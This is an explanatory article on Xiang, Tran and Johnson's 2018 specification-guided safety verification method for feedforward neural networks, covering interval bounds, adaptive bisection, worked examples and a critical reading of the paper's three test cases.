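# Specification-guided safety verification of feedforward neural networks (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018)

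## The verification problem and the authors' earlier grid method

Specification-guided safety verification is a method for proving that a neural network produces no unsafe output for any input in a given set. It applies to feedforward networks, which compute their output in successive layers, with no loops or memory. The method calculates limits on the outputs for a whole region of inputs at once, and cuts the region into smaller pieces only where those limits still allow an unsafe output. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), all at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, described it in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a preprint dated 18 December 2018. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2019) listed a talk on the paper for 25 March 2019, at its symposium on neural network verification at Stanford University.

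The authors wanted proofs because testing cannot show that a network is safe for every input. An engineer can run a network on thousands of inputs, but a joint angle or the brightness of a pixel varies continuously, so some inputs always remain untested. A correct output at one input is also weak evidence that the network is correct at nearby inputs, since researchers had already found that slight changes to an input can make a network's output wrong.

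In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella trained a small network to predict the position of an industrial robot's hand from its six joint angles. Every position in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and the typical prediction error was 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory. But their verifier found joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. It could prove only that predictions stay within 0.575 metres. Random sampling might have found the same fault, but as Pulina and Tacchella point out, sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee at best.

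Xiang and his co-authors also had a practical motive. They saw neural networks as confined to systems that meet only the lowest safety integrity levels, because methods to assure the networks' outputs were lacking. Pulina and Tacchella had made the same point in almost identical words, though they allowed for some exceptions. A safety integrity level is a grade from 1 to 4 for a safety function such as a train's automatic braking. A level 1 function must have less than one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours of operation, and a level 4 function less than one per 100 million hours. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the general standard for such functions, IEC 61508, does not recommend AI above level 1.

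Railways, at least, still use AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who are engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom. They consider formal verification useful, but they also want explanations that people can follow and a precise statement of the conditions in which a system may operate, so a proof about outputs would remove only one of several obstacles.

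### What counts as a proof

A layer of a feedforward network takes a list of numbers x and computes

y = φ(Wx + θ).

The matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector θ holds its biases. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its bias, and applies the activation function φ. One common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Other choices include tanh and the sigmoid, which are S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the whole network is a single function, Φ.

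Let X be the input set, for instance all the joint angles that a robot may use. The output set is everything the network can produce from it:

Y = {Φ(x) : x in X}.

Many authors call Y the reachable set. The safety specification S is the condition that every output must meet, and the outputs that break it form the unsafe region. The network is safe exactly when Y and the unsafe region share no points.

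Y is very hard to compute because the activation functions bend and fold the input set at every layer. Xiang and his co-authors cite a proof that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. They therefore replace Y with an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute and certain to contain Y.

If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe region, the network is safe, because every output in Y is also in the over-approximation. This holds however loose the over-approximation is.

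An overlap between the over-approximation and the unsafe region does not prove that the network is unsafe. Suppose a network has a single output, which is unsafe above 3, and the calculated range is −1 to 3.5. The true range might be 0 to 2, in which case the network is safe and the overlap comes entirely from slack in the calculation, or it might be 0 to 3.2, in which case the network is unsafe. The calculated range fits both cases, so a verifier with no other information must return "Uncertain". The amount by which the over-approximation exceeds the true output set is called conservativeness. Most of the work in this kind of verification is reducing conservativeness without requiring too much computation.

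### Maximum sensitivity

Xiang, Tran and Johnson had already proposed a method for this problem in 2017. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* covered the input set with a uniform grid. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in November 2018, a month before the specification-guided paper.

Each cell of the grid has a centre and a radius δ, and contains every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of the centre's. The method runs the network once at each centre, which gives one exact output per cell. It also requires the greatest distance the output can move from there as the input varies within the cell, which the authors call the maximum sensitivity. Earlier researchers had measured sensitivity as an average, which helps in improving training algorithms. An average can't be used in a safety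 proof, because it can be small even when one input in the cell moves the output a long way.

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. If each input to a neuron with weights ω₁, ω₂, … can shift by at most δ, the neuron's weighted sum can shift by at most δ(|ω₁| + |ω₂| + …). It shifts that far when every input shifts by δ and all the shifts push the sum in the same direction. The method requires the activation function to be monotonic, meaning it never decreases as its argument grows. The neuron's output therefore deviates most at one end of the sum's range, and two evaluations are enough to find the larger deviation. The method does this for every neuron in the layer and uses the largest deviation as the radius δ for the next layer.

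The preprint gives all the weights of a small network with 2 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, so the calculation is easy to follow by hand. The first hidden neuron has weights of −0.951 and −0.768. For the cell of radius 0.1 around the input (0.5, 0.5), its weighted sum is 0.324 at the centre and can shift by 0.1 × 1.719, or about 0.172, either way. After tanh, its output stays within 0.162 of its value at the centre. The outputs of the other four hidden neurons vary less, but the method assigns all five the radius 0.162. The weights of the second output neuron add up to 4.46 in absolute value, which gives a final radius of 4.46 × 0.162, or about 0.72.

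That is much too large, since the network's outputs at the corners of this cell differ from the central output by at most about 0.25. The layer-by-layer figure is therefore an upper limit on the maximum sensitivity, although Xiang and colleagues write the two as equal. An upper limit is enough for a proof, but the overestimate has two sources that matter later. First, the calculation lets all the hidden neurons deviate in the worst direction together, though possibly no single input can make them do so. Second, it gives every neuron in a layer the same radius. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Liu, Arnon and colleagues call the method MaxSens and note that a separate radius for each neuron gives a tighter result, while storing one number instead of several saves only some memory. In the cell above, separate radii would reduce the figure from 0.72 to about 0.49.

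Each further layer adds to the error because it starts from the inflated radius that the previous layer produced. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, acknowledge that the error builds up with depth and that only more cells, which require more computation, can offset it.

### From cells to a verdict

The method draws a square (a cube in higher dimensions) with the calculated radius around the exact output at each cell's centre. All the outputs from that cell lie inside the square. Since the cells cover the input set, the squares cover the output set, and their union is the over-approximation that the proof requires.

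The verification algorithm returns one of three answers. It returns "Unsafe" if one of the centres belongs to the input set and the network's output there is unsafe, and it gives that centre as a counterexample. It returns "Safe" if no square touches the unsafe region, and "Uncertain" otherwise. The algorithm is sound, meaning that its "Safe" answers are always true, and its "Unsafe" answers are reliable as well.

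Xiang and his co-authors first estimated the small network's output set for inputs between 0 and 1 in both coordinates, using four radii.

| Radius δ | Cells | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 |

The estimate became visibly tighter with each step. As a check, the authors also ran the network on 10,000 random inputs, and all the outputs fell inside the coarsest of the four estimates. Using 64 times as many cells took less than six times as long, because most of the time for the coarsest grid was a fixed overhead of about 0.04 seconds. Each additional cell adds a little over a ten-thousandth of a second, so on a large grid the time grows in proportion to the number of cells.

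A second check on the same network tested whether the first output stayed between −3.7 and −1.5, this time with the first input ranging from −1 to 2 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. The method returned "Uncertain" with a radius of 0.1, which gave 15 cells, and "Safe" with a radius of 0.05, which gave 60. The coarser grid had overestimated the range of outputs by too much to prove that the network was safe.

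In the preprint's test on a robotic arm, 5,000 random runs produced no unsafe output, but the authors did not treat this as proof and called the network safe only after a finer grid had confirmed it.

### The price of a uniform grid

A cell of radius δ is 2δ wide, so an input set with sides of length 1 needs 1/(2δ) cells along each side, rounded up. With n inputs the total is

(1/(2δ))ⁿ.

(The preprint gives this formula for a box from −1 to 1, which would actually need 1/δ cells per side, but the small example matches the version given here.) Halving the radius doubles the number of cells along every side, which multiplies the total by 2ⁿ. This is a factor of 4 for two inputs, as in the table, and 1,024 for ten.

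The first grid also grows with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a radius of 0.1 requires 5¹⁰ cells, or nearly 10 million, which would take about 20 minutes at the speed of the small example. If the result were "Uncertain", the next grid would halve the radius, which roughly halves the slack, but it would have 10 billion cells and take about two weeks. Even that estimate generously assumes that a network with ten inputs needs no more time per cell than one with two.

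The grid method has the advantage of accepting any monotonic activation function, whereas many verifiers of the time handled only ReLU. Liu et al. add that different cells can be processed in parallel and that the number of boxes stays the same from layer to layer. In exact methods for ReLU networks, the number of regions can grow quickly, because a single layer of k neurons can split one region into as many as 2ᵏ pieces. Liu et al. still conclude that the grid method suits networks with few inputs, because with many inputs a fine grid has too many cells to process and a coarse one gives results too loose to use.

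Much of this computation is unnecessary, because the grid has one radius for the whole input set. The squares have to be small where the outputs come closest to the unsafe region. Where the outputs are farther away, squares ten times the size may be enough, but the method shrinks those cells too. In the second check, going from 15 cells to 60 meant dividing every cell, including any whose square was already clear of the unsafe region. If, for example, only 3 of the 15 cells had squares that overlapped the unsafe region, dividing each of those into 4 would have made 24 cells in all.

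In the 2018 paper, Xiang and colleagues concluded that most of the computation in their earlier method was unnecessary for deciding whether a network is safe. That method tried to describe the output set as tightly as possible and only then compared it with the specification. A safety check only has to establish which side of a boundary the outputs lie on, which doesn't require an accurate picture of the whole output set. They therefore used the specification from the start to decide which parts of the input set to divide further.

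## How the algorithm decides where to cut

The 2018 algorithm works on boxes of inputs. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for each box, and cuts the box in half whenever those bounds still reach the unsafe region. Its speed and reliability are limited by that calculation.

### The interval bound

A box gives each input xⱼ a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. Take a neuron with weights ω₁, ω₂, … and bias θ. Its weighted sum is smallest when every term in it is smallest. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the lower limit of its input, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at the upper limit. So the neuron's output is at least

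φ(Σ⁺ ωⱼlⱼ + Σ⁻ ωⱼuⱼ + θ),

where Σ⁺ adds up the terms with positive weights and Σ⁻ those with negative weights. The upper limit uses the opposite ends:

φ(Σ⁺ ωⱼuⱼ + Σ⁻ ωⱼlⱼ + θ).

For example, let a ReLU neuron have weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is at least 2×0 − 3×1 + 1 = −2 and at most 2×1 − 3×0 + 1 = 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3.

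The limits for all the neurons in a layer form a box, which is the input box for the next layer. The box that comes out of the last layer is the interval bound. Calculating it takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, because it uses every weight once for a lower limit and once for an upper one.

Like the grid method, the formula works only if φ never decreases, so that the smallest and largest sums give the smallest and largest outputs. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid meet this condition, but GELU, an activation function common in language models, does not. For sums between −3 and 0, GELU is about −0.004 and 0 at the two ends, but the formula would miss its drop to about −0.17 in between.

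The 2018 preprint omits φ from these formulas, which must be a slip, since the sentence before them applies φ to both ends. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formulas with φ. Code based on the preprint should include φ, because without it the limits can exclude outputs that the network produces.

The interval bound is tighter than the maximum sensitivity that the authors used before, because it keeps separate limits for each neuron. For the cell around (0.5, 0.5) in the small tanh network, it gives the second output a range 0.92 wide, compared with about 1.44 for maximum sensitivity. Much of the 0.92 is still overestimate, because the interval bound also allows all the neurons to take their worst values at once.

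### The steps

The user supplies the network, an input set X, the unsafe region and a tolerance ε. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Enclose X in a box, using the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. Calculate the interval bound for this box and put the box on a list.
2. Take any box off the list. If its interval bound misses the unsafe region, discard the box, since all its outputs are safe.
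3. If the bound touches the unsafe region and the box is wider than ε, bisect the box. Drop any half that contains no point of X. Calculate the interval bound for each remaining half and add it to the list.
4. If the bound touches the unsafe region and the box is no wider than ε, stop and return "Uncertain".
5. When the list is empty, return "Safe".

The algorithm is sound because the list is empty only when every input in X lies in a box whose interval bound does not intersect the unsafe region.

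The preprint doesn't specify which box to take off the list next. The order doesn't change the amount of work needed for a "Safe" answer, because the algorithm must eventually cut every box that fails the test. It does affect how much memory the list uses and how soon the algorithm returns "Uncertain". A single box is enough to produce that answer, and the algorithm then abandons the rest of the list. In that case, Xiang, Tran and Johnson recommend trying again with a smaller tolerance.

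### Where the idea came from

Xiang and his co-authors were inspired by the Moore-Skelboe algorithm, which finds the lowest value of a function over a box even when the function has an unknown number of local minima. As van Emden and Moa explain in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound for the function on each box and always splits the box with the lowest bound, so boxes far from the minimum tend to stay whole. The safety algorithm also cuts adaptively, but its task is easier. It only has to show that no output crosses a boundary, not find the most extreme output, so it can drop a box once it has shown that no output from that box crosses the boundary.

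The preprint also compares the method to two techniques for checking hardware and software. One is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name. It starts with a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. In their example, the model merges a traffic light's green and yellow states into one state, "go". The modelled light can stay at "go" forever and never turn red, which the real light cannot do. When the technique finds a violation in the model, it checks whether the real system could produce it. If so, it reports the violation, and if not, it splits the state responsible and tries again. A loose interval bound is a simplified model in much the same sense, and bisection refines it only where it is too coarse to determine whether the network is safe.

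The other comparison is with property directed reachability, which Aaron Bradley published in 2010. In *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton describe how it works backwards from a system's bad states and collects only the facts it needs to show that the system cannot reach them. The principle that the property under test should direct the work also applies to neural networks. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, both techniques can return a genuine counterexample.

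### A worked example

A network with one input shows how the cutting goes. It has two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 7)
y = h₁ − h₂

The input x ranges from 0 to 8, and an output is unsafe if it is 7.3 or more. The output equals x up to x = 7. Above that, h₁ and h₂ rise together and the output stays at 7. The true outputs therefore range from 0 to 7, so the network is safe.

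The first interval bound cannot show this. Over the whole input range h₁ lies between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the lower limit on y is 0 − 1 = −1 and the upper limit is 8 − 0 = 8. The upper limit combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 8, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only at x = 7 or below. The algorithm cuts the box and continues:

| Input box | h₁ | h₂ | Bound on y | Result |
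|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 8 | cut |
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 4 | clear |
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 8 | cut |
| 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0 | 4 to 6 | clear |
| 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 5 to 8 | cut |
| 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | 0 | 6 to 7 | clear |
| 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 6 to 8 | cut |
| 7 to 7.5 | 7 to 7.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 | cut |
| 7.5 to 8 | 7.5 to 8 | 0.5 to 1 | 6.5 to 7.5 | cut |
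| four boxes of width 0.25 between 7 and 8 | width 0.25 | width 0.25 | 6.75 to 7.25 | clear |

The algorithm examines 13 boxes and ends with 7. A uniform grid made by halving, with the same interval bound, needs 32 cells. Cells of width 0.5 fail between 7 and 8, so every cell in the grid must be 0.25 wide. The grid therefore uses 28 cells for the inputs from 0 to 7, where the algorithm needs three boxes.

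Any tolerance below 0.5 produces this result. With a tolerance of exactly 0.5, the algorithm would return "Uncertain" when it reached one of the two boxes of that width, because the bound still touches the unsafe region.

### How quickly the bound tightens

Cutting helps because a narrower input box gives a narrower output box. Xiang and his co-authors put a number on this:

output width ≤ γ × input width,

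where the width of a box is its longest side. The constant γ is a product over the layers. Each layer contributes the norm of its weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch its input, times the Lipschitz constant of its activation function, which is the function's steepest slope. The slope is at most 1 for ReLU and tanh and at most ¼ for the sigmoid. Since γ is a product, it can become very large in a deep network. Five ReLU layers with a norm of 3 each already give 243.

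The preprint doesn't specify which matrix norm the theorem uses, and the theorem fails for one common choice, the spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. A rotation by 45 degrees leaves all lengths unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, and the theorem would imply that the box around a rotated box is no wider than the original. But a square with sides of length 1, turned by 45 degrees, measures √2 from corner to corner, so the box around it is √2 wide.

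The norm that works is the largest absolute row sum, which is the biggest total found by adding up the absolute values of the weights in each row. Each row of the rotation matrix holds two entries of size 1/√2, which add up to the required √2. In general, if X and Y are intervals, the width of aX + bY is |a| times the width of X plus |b| times the width of Y, a rule that Brucker and Stell (2025) proved with a computer proof assistant in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*. A neuron's weighted sum is therefore at most as wide as the widest input times the neuron's absolute row sum, and φ multiplies that width by at most its steepest slope. Applying this layer by layer gives the theorem. In the paper on the grid method, Xiang and colleagues state that they use the infinity norm, which for a matrix is the largest absolute row sum, so they probably meant it in the later preprint too.

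The proof in the preprint relies on a lemma that is false as printed, namely that the interval bound never stretches a box by more than the network can stretch distances. In the worked example, the network's output never changes by more than its input does, yet the interval bound turns the box from 7 to 8, which is 1 wide, into the range 6 to 8, which is 2 wide. The theorem still holds, because the layer-by-layer argument proves it without the lemma. For this network γ is 2 (the row sums are 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second), so the box from 7 to 8 reaches the theorem's limit exactly.

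### When the answer must be "Safe"

The width theorem also shows when the algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. Suppose every true output is at least a distance d from the unsafe region, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. Any box narrower than d/γ then has an interval bound narrower than d. That bound contains at least one true output, because the algorithm drops boxes that contain no input from X. Every other point in the bound is less than d from that output, so the whole bound is safe and the algorithm discards the box.

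So the algorithm returns "Safe" for any tolerance below d/γ, provided the boxes do shrink. In the example d is 0.3 and γ is 2, so any tolerance below 0.15 is sure to work. Boxes of width 0.25 were already narrow enough, because only half of the slack in the bound lies above the true output. In practice a user can't calculate the right tolerance in advance, because knowing d would mean already knowing that the network is safe.

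The proviso about shrinking matters because the preprint doesn't specify which side of the box to bisect. If a program always cut the first side of a two-input box, the strips would get thinner, but their longest side would never get shorter. The width would never reach the tolerance, and the program could run forever. Always cutting the longest side avoids this. Other rules also work, and Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, worked out which ones allow interval methods of this kind to converge.

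Cutting the longest side also gives a limit on the number of boxes. The algorithm cuts a box only if its longest side is at least d/γ, so no cut leaves a side shorter than d/(2γ). If the first box has width w, at most 2γw/d pieces fit along each side, and with n inputs the total is at most about

(2γw/d)ⁿ.

For the worked example this comes to about 107 boxes, but the algorithm needed only 7. With ten inputs and the same ratio, it would be about 2 × 10²⁰. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the newer algorithm has the same weakness as the uniform grid.

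The algorithm does the most work when the outputs stay close to the unsafe region throughout the input set. Suppose x in the example ranged from 7 to 15 instead. The output would be 7 everywhere, so the algorithm would have to cut every box down to a width of 0.25, and it would examine 63 boxes to end with 32. A uniform grid that started with the right cell size would have examined only 32. The specification saves work only to the extent that large parts of the input set have outputs well away from the unsafe region.

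A cleverer way of cutting is unlikely to remove the exponential growth altogether. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces. One can verify such a network by checking every piece, but the time this takes grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs. They proved that this brute-force approach is essentially the best possible, even with a single hidden layer. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. The result applies to methods that always reach a verdict, even in the hardest cases. A method that may answer "Uncertain" can stop early, and many practical networks are easier to verify than the worst case.

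### No "Unsafe" verdict

The algorithm returns either "Safe" or "Uncertain". The earlier grid method could also return "Unsafe", because it ran the network at the centre of every cell. The 2018 algorithm never runs the network on an individual input, so it never finds a counterexample.

This wastes a lot of work if the network is unsafe. A box that contains an unsafe input can never pass the test, so the algorithm keeps cutting until some box reaches the tolerance. Suppose the limit in the worked example were 6.9 instead of 7.3. The network would then be unsafe, since it outputs 7 for every input from 7 upwards. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm would have to halve the original box ten times before it could stop, and it would then return "Uncertain". If it also ran the network at the midpoint of each box that fails the test, it would find an unsafe output at the third such box, the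 one from 6 to 8, whose midpoint gives an output of 7. This would add little time, since one run of the network takes about half as long as computing one interval bound.

A user who gets "Uncertain" can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the tolerance is too large, and trying smaller tolerances may never resolve it. The algorithm can return "Uncertain" for a safe network at every tolerance if the network's outputs reach the boundary of the unsafe region. If the example counted only outputs above 7 as unsafe, the network would be safe, but d would be zero. For any box between 7 and 8, the upper limit on the output is 7 plus the width of the box, so even the smallest box there would touch the unsafe region.

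## Three test cases: a random network, a robotic arm and handwritten digits

Xiang, Tran and Johnson tested the algorithm on three networks, and every run they reported ended in "Safe", so the tests don't show how long the algorithm runs on an unsafe network before it stops. Two of the three cases allow a comparison with the uniform grid.

### The random network

The first network has two inputs, five hidden layers of ten neurons each, two outputs, and randomly generated weights and biases. Both inputs range from −5 to 5, and the network is unsafe if both outputs can be 1 or more at the same time. Xiang and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.01 and ran the algorithm in MATLAB on a personal computer with a 1.6 GHz processor. For comparison, they give figures for their earlier method, which combines a uniform grid with maximum sensitivity.

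| Method | Boxes | Time (seconds) | Time per box (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cutting | 4,095 | 21.45 | 5.24 |
| Uniform grid | 111,556 | 294.37 | 2.64 |

Guided cutting needed 3.67% of the boxes and 7.28% of the time that the earlier method did. According to the preprint's introduction, the method needs about 3% to 7% of the earlier one's computation. That range seems to combine the two figures, though only the 7.28% measures time.

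The grid had 334 cells along each side, so each cell was about 0.03 wide. The guided boxes varied in size and on average covered 27 times the area of a grid cell. The tolerance allowed the algorithm to halve each side ten times, and a grid that fine would have had over a million cells.

Each guided box took twice as long as a grid cell, probably because the count leaves out boxes that the algorithm later cut. The text and captions describe the 4,095 boxes as the final ones, which together cover the input square. To end with N boxes, the algorithm has to calculate 2N − 1 interval bounds, one for each final box and one for each box it cuts. That makes 8,189 bounds at 2.62 milliseconds each, almost exactly the time for one grid cell.

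Both 4,095 and the 15 boxes in the robotic arm test are one less than a power of two, so they may be the total number of boxes the algorithm examined rather than the number it ended with, which would be 2,048 in the first test and 8 in the second. If so, the saving in boxes would be about twice as large as reported. The running time would be the same, so time is the safer basis for comparison.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving comes from guided cutting, because the earlier method, as published, also has looser bounds. For one cell of the small tanh network, which has only one hidden layer, the earlier method's range for the second output was 1.56 times as wide as the interval bound. The random network has five hidden layers, and the excess width carries over from each layer to the next.

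Suppose each hidden layer widened the earlier method's ranges by a factor of 1.4 relative to the interval bound's. After five layers they would be more than five times as wide. A uniform grid that used the interval bound could then have cells about five times as wide, so it would need only 67 per side, or 4,489 in total. That is only slightly more than the guided algorithm's 4,095 boxes, so the better bounds would account for nearly all of the saving. The factor of 1.4 is a guess, but nothing in the preprint rules it out.

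Xiang, Tran and Johnson may have used the same bounds for both methods. The nearly equal times per bound are consistent with that. In their 2020 tests on the robotic arm, Xiang and colleagues also got the same output range from the grid and from adaptive cutting, to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the two methods used different kinds of bound. But the 2018 preprint cites the earlier method without mentioning any change to it.

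A fair test would run a uniform grid and the guided algorithm with identical bounds. Software for this already exists, because the version of the grid method in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* has a setting that produces exactly the interval bound.

The result also depends on the grid's radius, which was apparently 0.015. The preprint doesn't say whether this was the largest radius that worked. With a radius of 0.02, the grid would have had 62,500 cells, and the guided algorithm's share would have been 6.55% instead of 3.67%.

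The table is unfair to the newer, guided algorithm in one respect. A user of the grid method has to guess a radius and start again with a smaller one if the answer is "Uncertain". The guided algorithm finds suitable box sizes in a single run if the tolerance is small enough, and a smaller tolerance doesn't slow down a run that ends in "Safe".

Still, this result comes from one network with one unsafe region. The saving depends on how much of the input square has outputs well away from that region, so other random weights, or a limit of 2 instead of 1, could greatly increase or reduce it. The preprint doesn't report how the saving varies across random networks.

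### The robotic arm

The second test uses a network that predicts where the end of a two-jointed robotic arm will be. Its inputs are the two joint angles, its outputs are the coordinates x and y of the arm's end, and between them is one hidden layer of five tanh neurons. Xiang and colleagues had introduced this example with the grid method. They divided the possible angles into three zones:

- In the normal working zone, where the arm spends most of its time, both angles are between 75 and 105 degrees. All the training data came from this zone.
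- The buffering zone extends the range to between 60 and 120 degrees. The arm occasionally moves into it.
- The forbidden zone contains all other angles, which the arm never uses.

The safety specification requires x to stay between −14 and 3, and y between 1 and 17, whenever both joint angles are between 60 and 120 degrees. The normal working zone covers only a quarter of these angle combinations, so most of the check covers combinations for which the network had no training data. Verification makes sense here because good accuracy on the training data is little help in predicting what a network will do outside it.

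With a radius of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the grid had 121 cells and the method returned "Uncertain". With a radius of 0.02, the grid had 729 cells and the method returned "Safe". The specification-guided algorithm also returned "Safe", with 15 boxes in 0.27 seconds.

The newer algorithm's 15 boxes are about 2% of the grid's 729 cells, but here too the bounds differ, because the 729 cells come from the original paper on maximum sensitivity. The first grid failed with 121 cells, whereas the newer algorithm succeeded with boxes that were on average eight times as large. Some of those boxes may have been small, but most must have been much larger than the failed grid's cells. The newer algorithm's tighter bound probably accounts for much of the reduction.

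The 0.27-second runtime is a poor measure of the method's speed. It works out to 18 milliseconds per box, over three times as long as in the first test, although this network is far smaller, so most of that time must be fixed overhead. The preprint also gives no time for the grid on this example.

The specification is also easy to meet. In the 2020 tests on this arm, the calculated outputs stayed at least 1.8 units inside every limit. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) proved much stricter limits with even fewer cuts. Its method records how each neuron's value depends on the inputs, so it doesn't combine worst cases that can't occur together. With 8 cuts, it proved in 0.058 seconds that x never exceeds 1.2, where the original specification allowed 3.

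That experiment also measured how much the choice of cuts matters. There are about 366,000 ways to make 8 cuts in this example, counting every choice of which box to cut and along which angle. Only 336 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, prove the limit of 1.2. The method found one of these by always cutting the angle with the most influence on the property under test. The best possible choice needs 7 cuts. The 2018 algorithm uses the specification to decide whether to cut a box, but it has no similar rule for choosing which side to cut.

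Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, used the same arm model to separate the effect of better partitioning from that of tighter bounds. They gave each method two seconds to outline all the positions the network can predict, and measured the error as the surplus area inside the outline. They started from the 2020 algorithm by Xiang and his co-authors, which already partitions adaptively and uses the interval bound.

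When Everett and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing the next box, so that the program always cut the one whose outputs stuck out farthest, the error fell by 80%. When they also replaced the interval bound with a tighter one, it fell by 96% in total. The tighter bound therefore removed 80% of the remaining error, so the two changes mattered about equally in this example. Neither figure measures the advantage over a uniform grid, but they make it doubtful that the 2018 savings come from guided cutting alone.

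The proof in the arm test covers the position that the network predicts, which may differ from the real arm's position. (Basic trigonometry gives the exact position of a two-jointed arm, so the network is only a test case.) To draw a conclusion about the real arm, an engineer would also need a bound on the network's error over the whole square of angles, including the three quarters without training data. The paper doesn't provide this bound. Given the margin of 1.8 units, an error below 1.8 in each coordinate would keep the real arm within the limits.

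### Handwritten digits

The third network recognises handwritten digits in images of 20 by 20 pixels. It has 400 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 25 neurons and 10 outputs (one per digit). All the neurons use the sigmoid activation function. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output. Xiang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and report an accuracy of about 97.5%, apparently on those same images.

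This network is small enough for a classroom exercise. The preprint describes the images in almost the same words as an exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, which the blogger gtraskas worked through in *Neural Networks Learning* (2018). A University of Oslo exercise gives students 5,000 such images and a trained network that also has 25 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

This test checked whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer. Xiang, Tran and Johnson let each pixel in a 3-by-3 patch in the top left corner rise or fall by up to 0.5 and kept the other 391 pixels fixed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.5 is half the full range. The input set is a box with sides of length 1 for the nine varying pixels and length 0 for the rest.

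An output is unsafe if some other digit scores at least as high as the digit the network assigned to the original image. The algorithm can rule this out for a whole box of inputs only if the lower bound on the assigned digit's score exceeds the upper bound on every other digit's score. Suppose the network classifies an image as a 2, and the score for 2 stays between 0.7 and 0.9 across the box. If no other score can exceed 0.4, every input in the box is classified as a 2, but if the score for 1 might reach 0.75, the ranges overlap and the algorithm has to split the box.

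An example of MNIST image verification in the documentation for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, uses the same check. It simplifies the check by subtracting the chosen digit's output from each of the others and requiring every difference to be below zero.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson describe one image in detail, a 2, and report that the algorithm proved the network's answer safe after 512 bisections. This number probably comes from halving the range of each of the nine pixels once, which produces 2⁹ = 512 boxes. (Strictly, that takes 511 cuts, since each cut adds one box.) If so, the final boxes were the same as those in a uniform grid with two cells per pixel. Guided cutting would then have taken about twice as long as that grid on this image, because it would have had to check 511 larger boxes first.

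The number of boxes grows quickly as more pixels vary. Halving each pixel's range once in a 4-by-4 patch would produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 boxes. Halving it twice would produce 262,144 boxes for the 3-by-3 patch and over 4 billion for the 4-by-4 patch. For the whole image, even one halving per pixel would produce a number of boxes with 121 digits. The result therefore shows only that the method can handle nine varying inputs, although the network has 400.

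The position of the patch probably also helped. According to *The MNIST Database*, the collection's web page, its creators scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box without changing its proportions. The digit reaches the edges of its box but seldom the corners, so the patch is usually blank. Ordinary training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so weights on blank pixels hardly change from their small starting values. Changing pixels in the middle of the image, where the strokes of different digits cross, would be a much harder test.

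Xiang, Tran and Johnson then applied the algorithm to all 5,000 images and proved that no change of this kind alters the network's answer for any of them. They don't report how many boxes or how much time this took. A single interval bound for the whole patch may have been enough for images where one digit scores well above the others.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson conclude that the network keeps its accuracy of 97.5% under all such changes. That is correct for these images, but it also means the network gives the same wrong answer for about 125 of them, however the corner changes. The proof doesn't extend to new images, because each one would need its own run.

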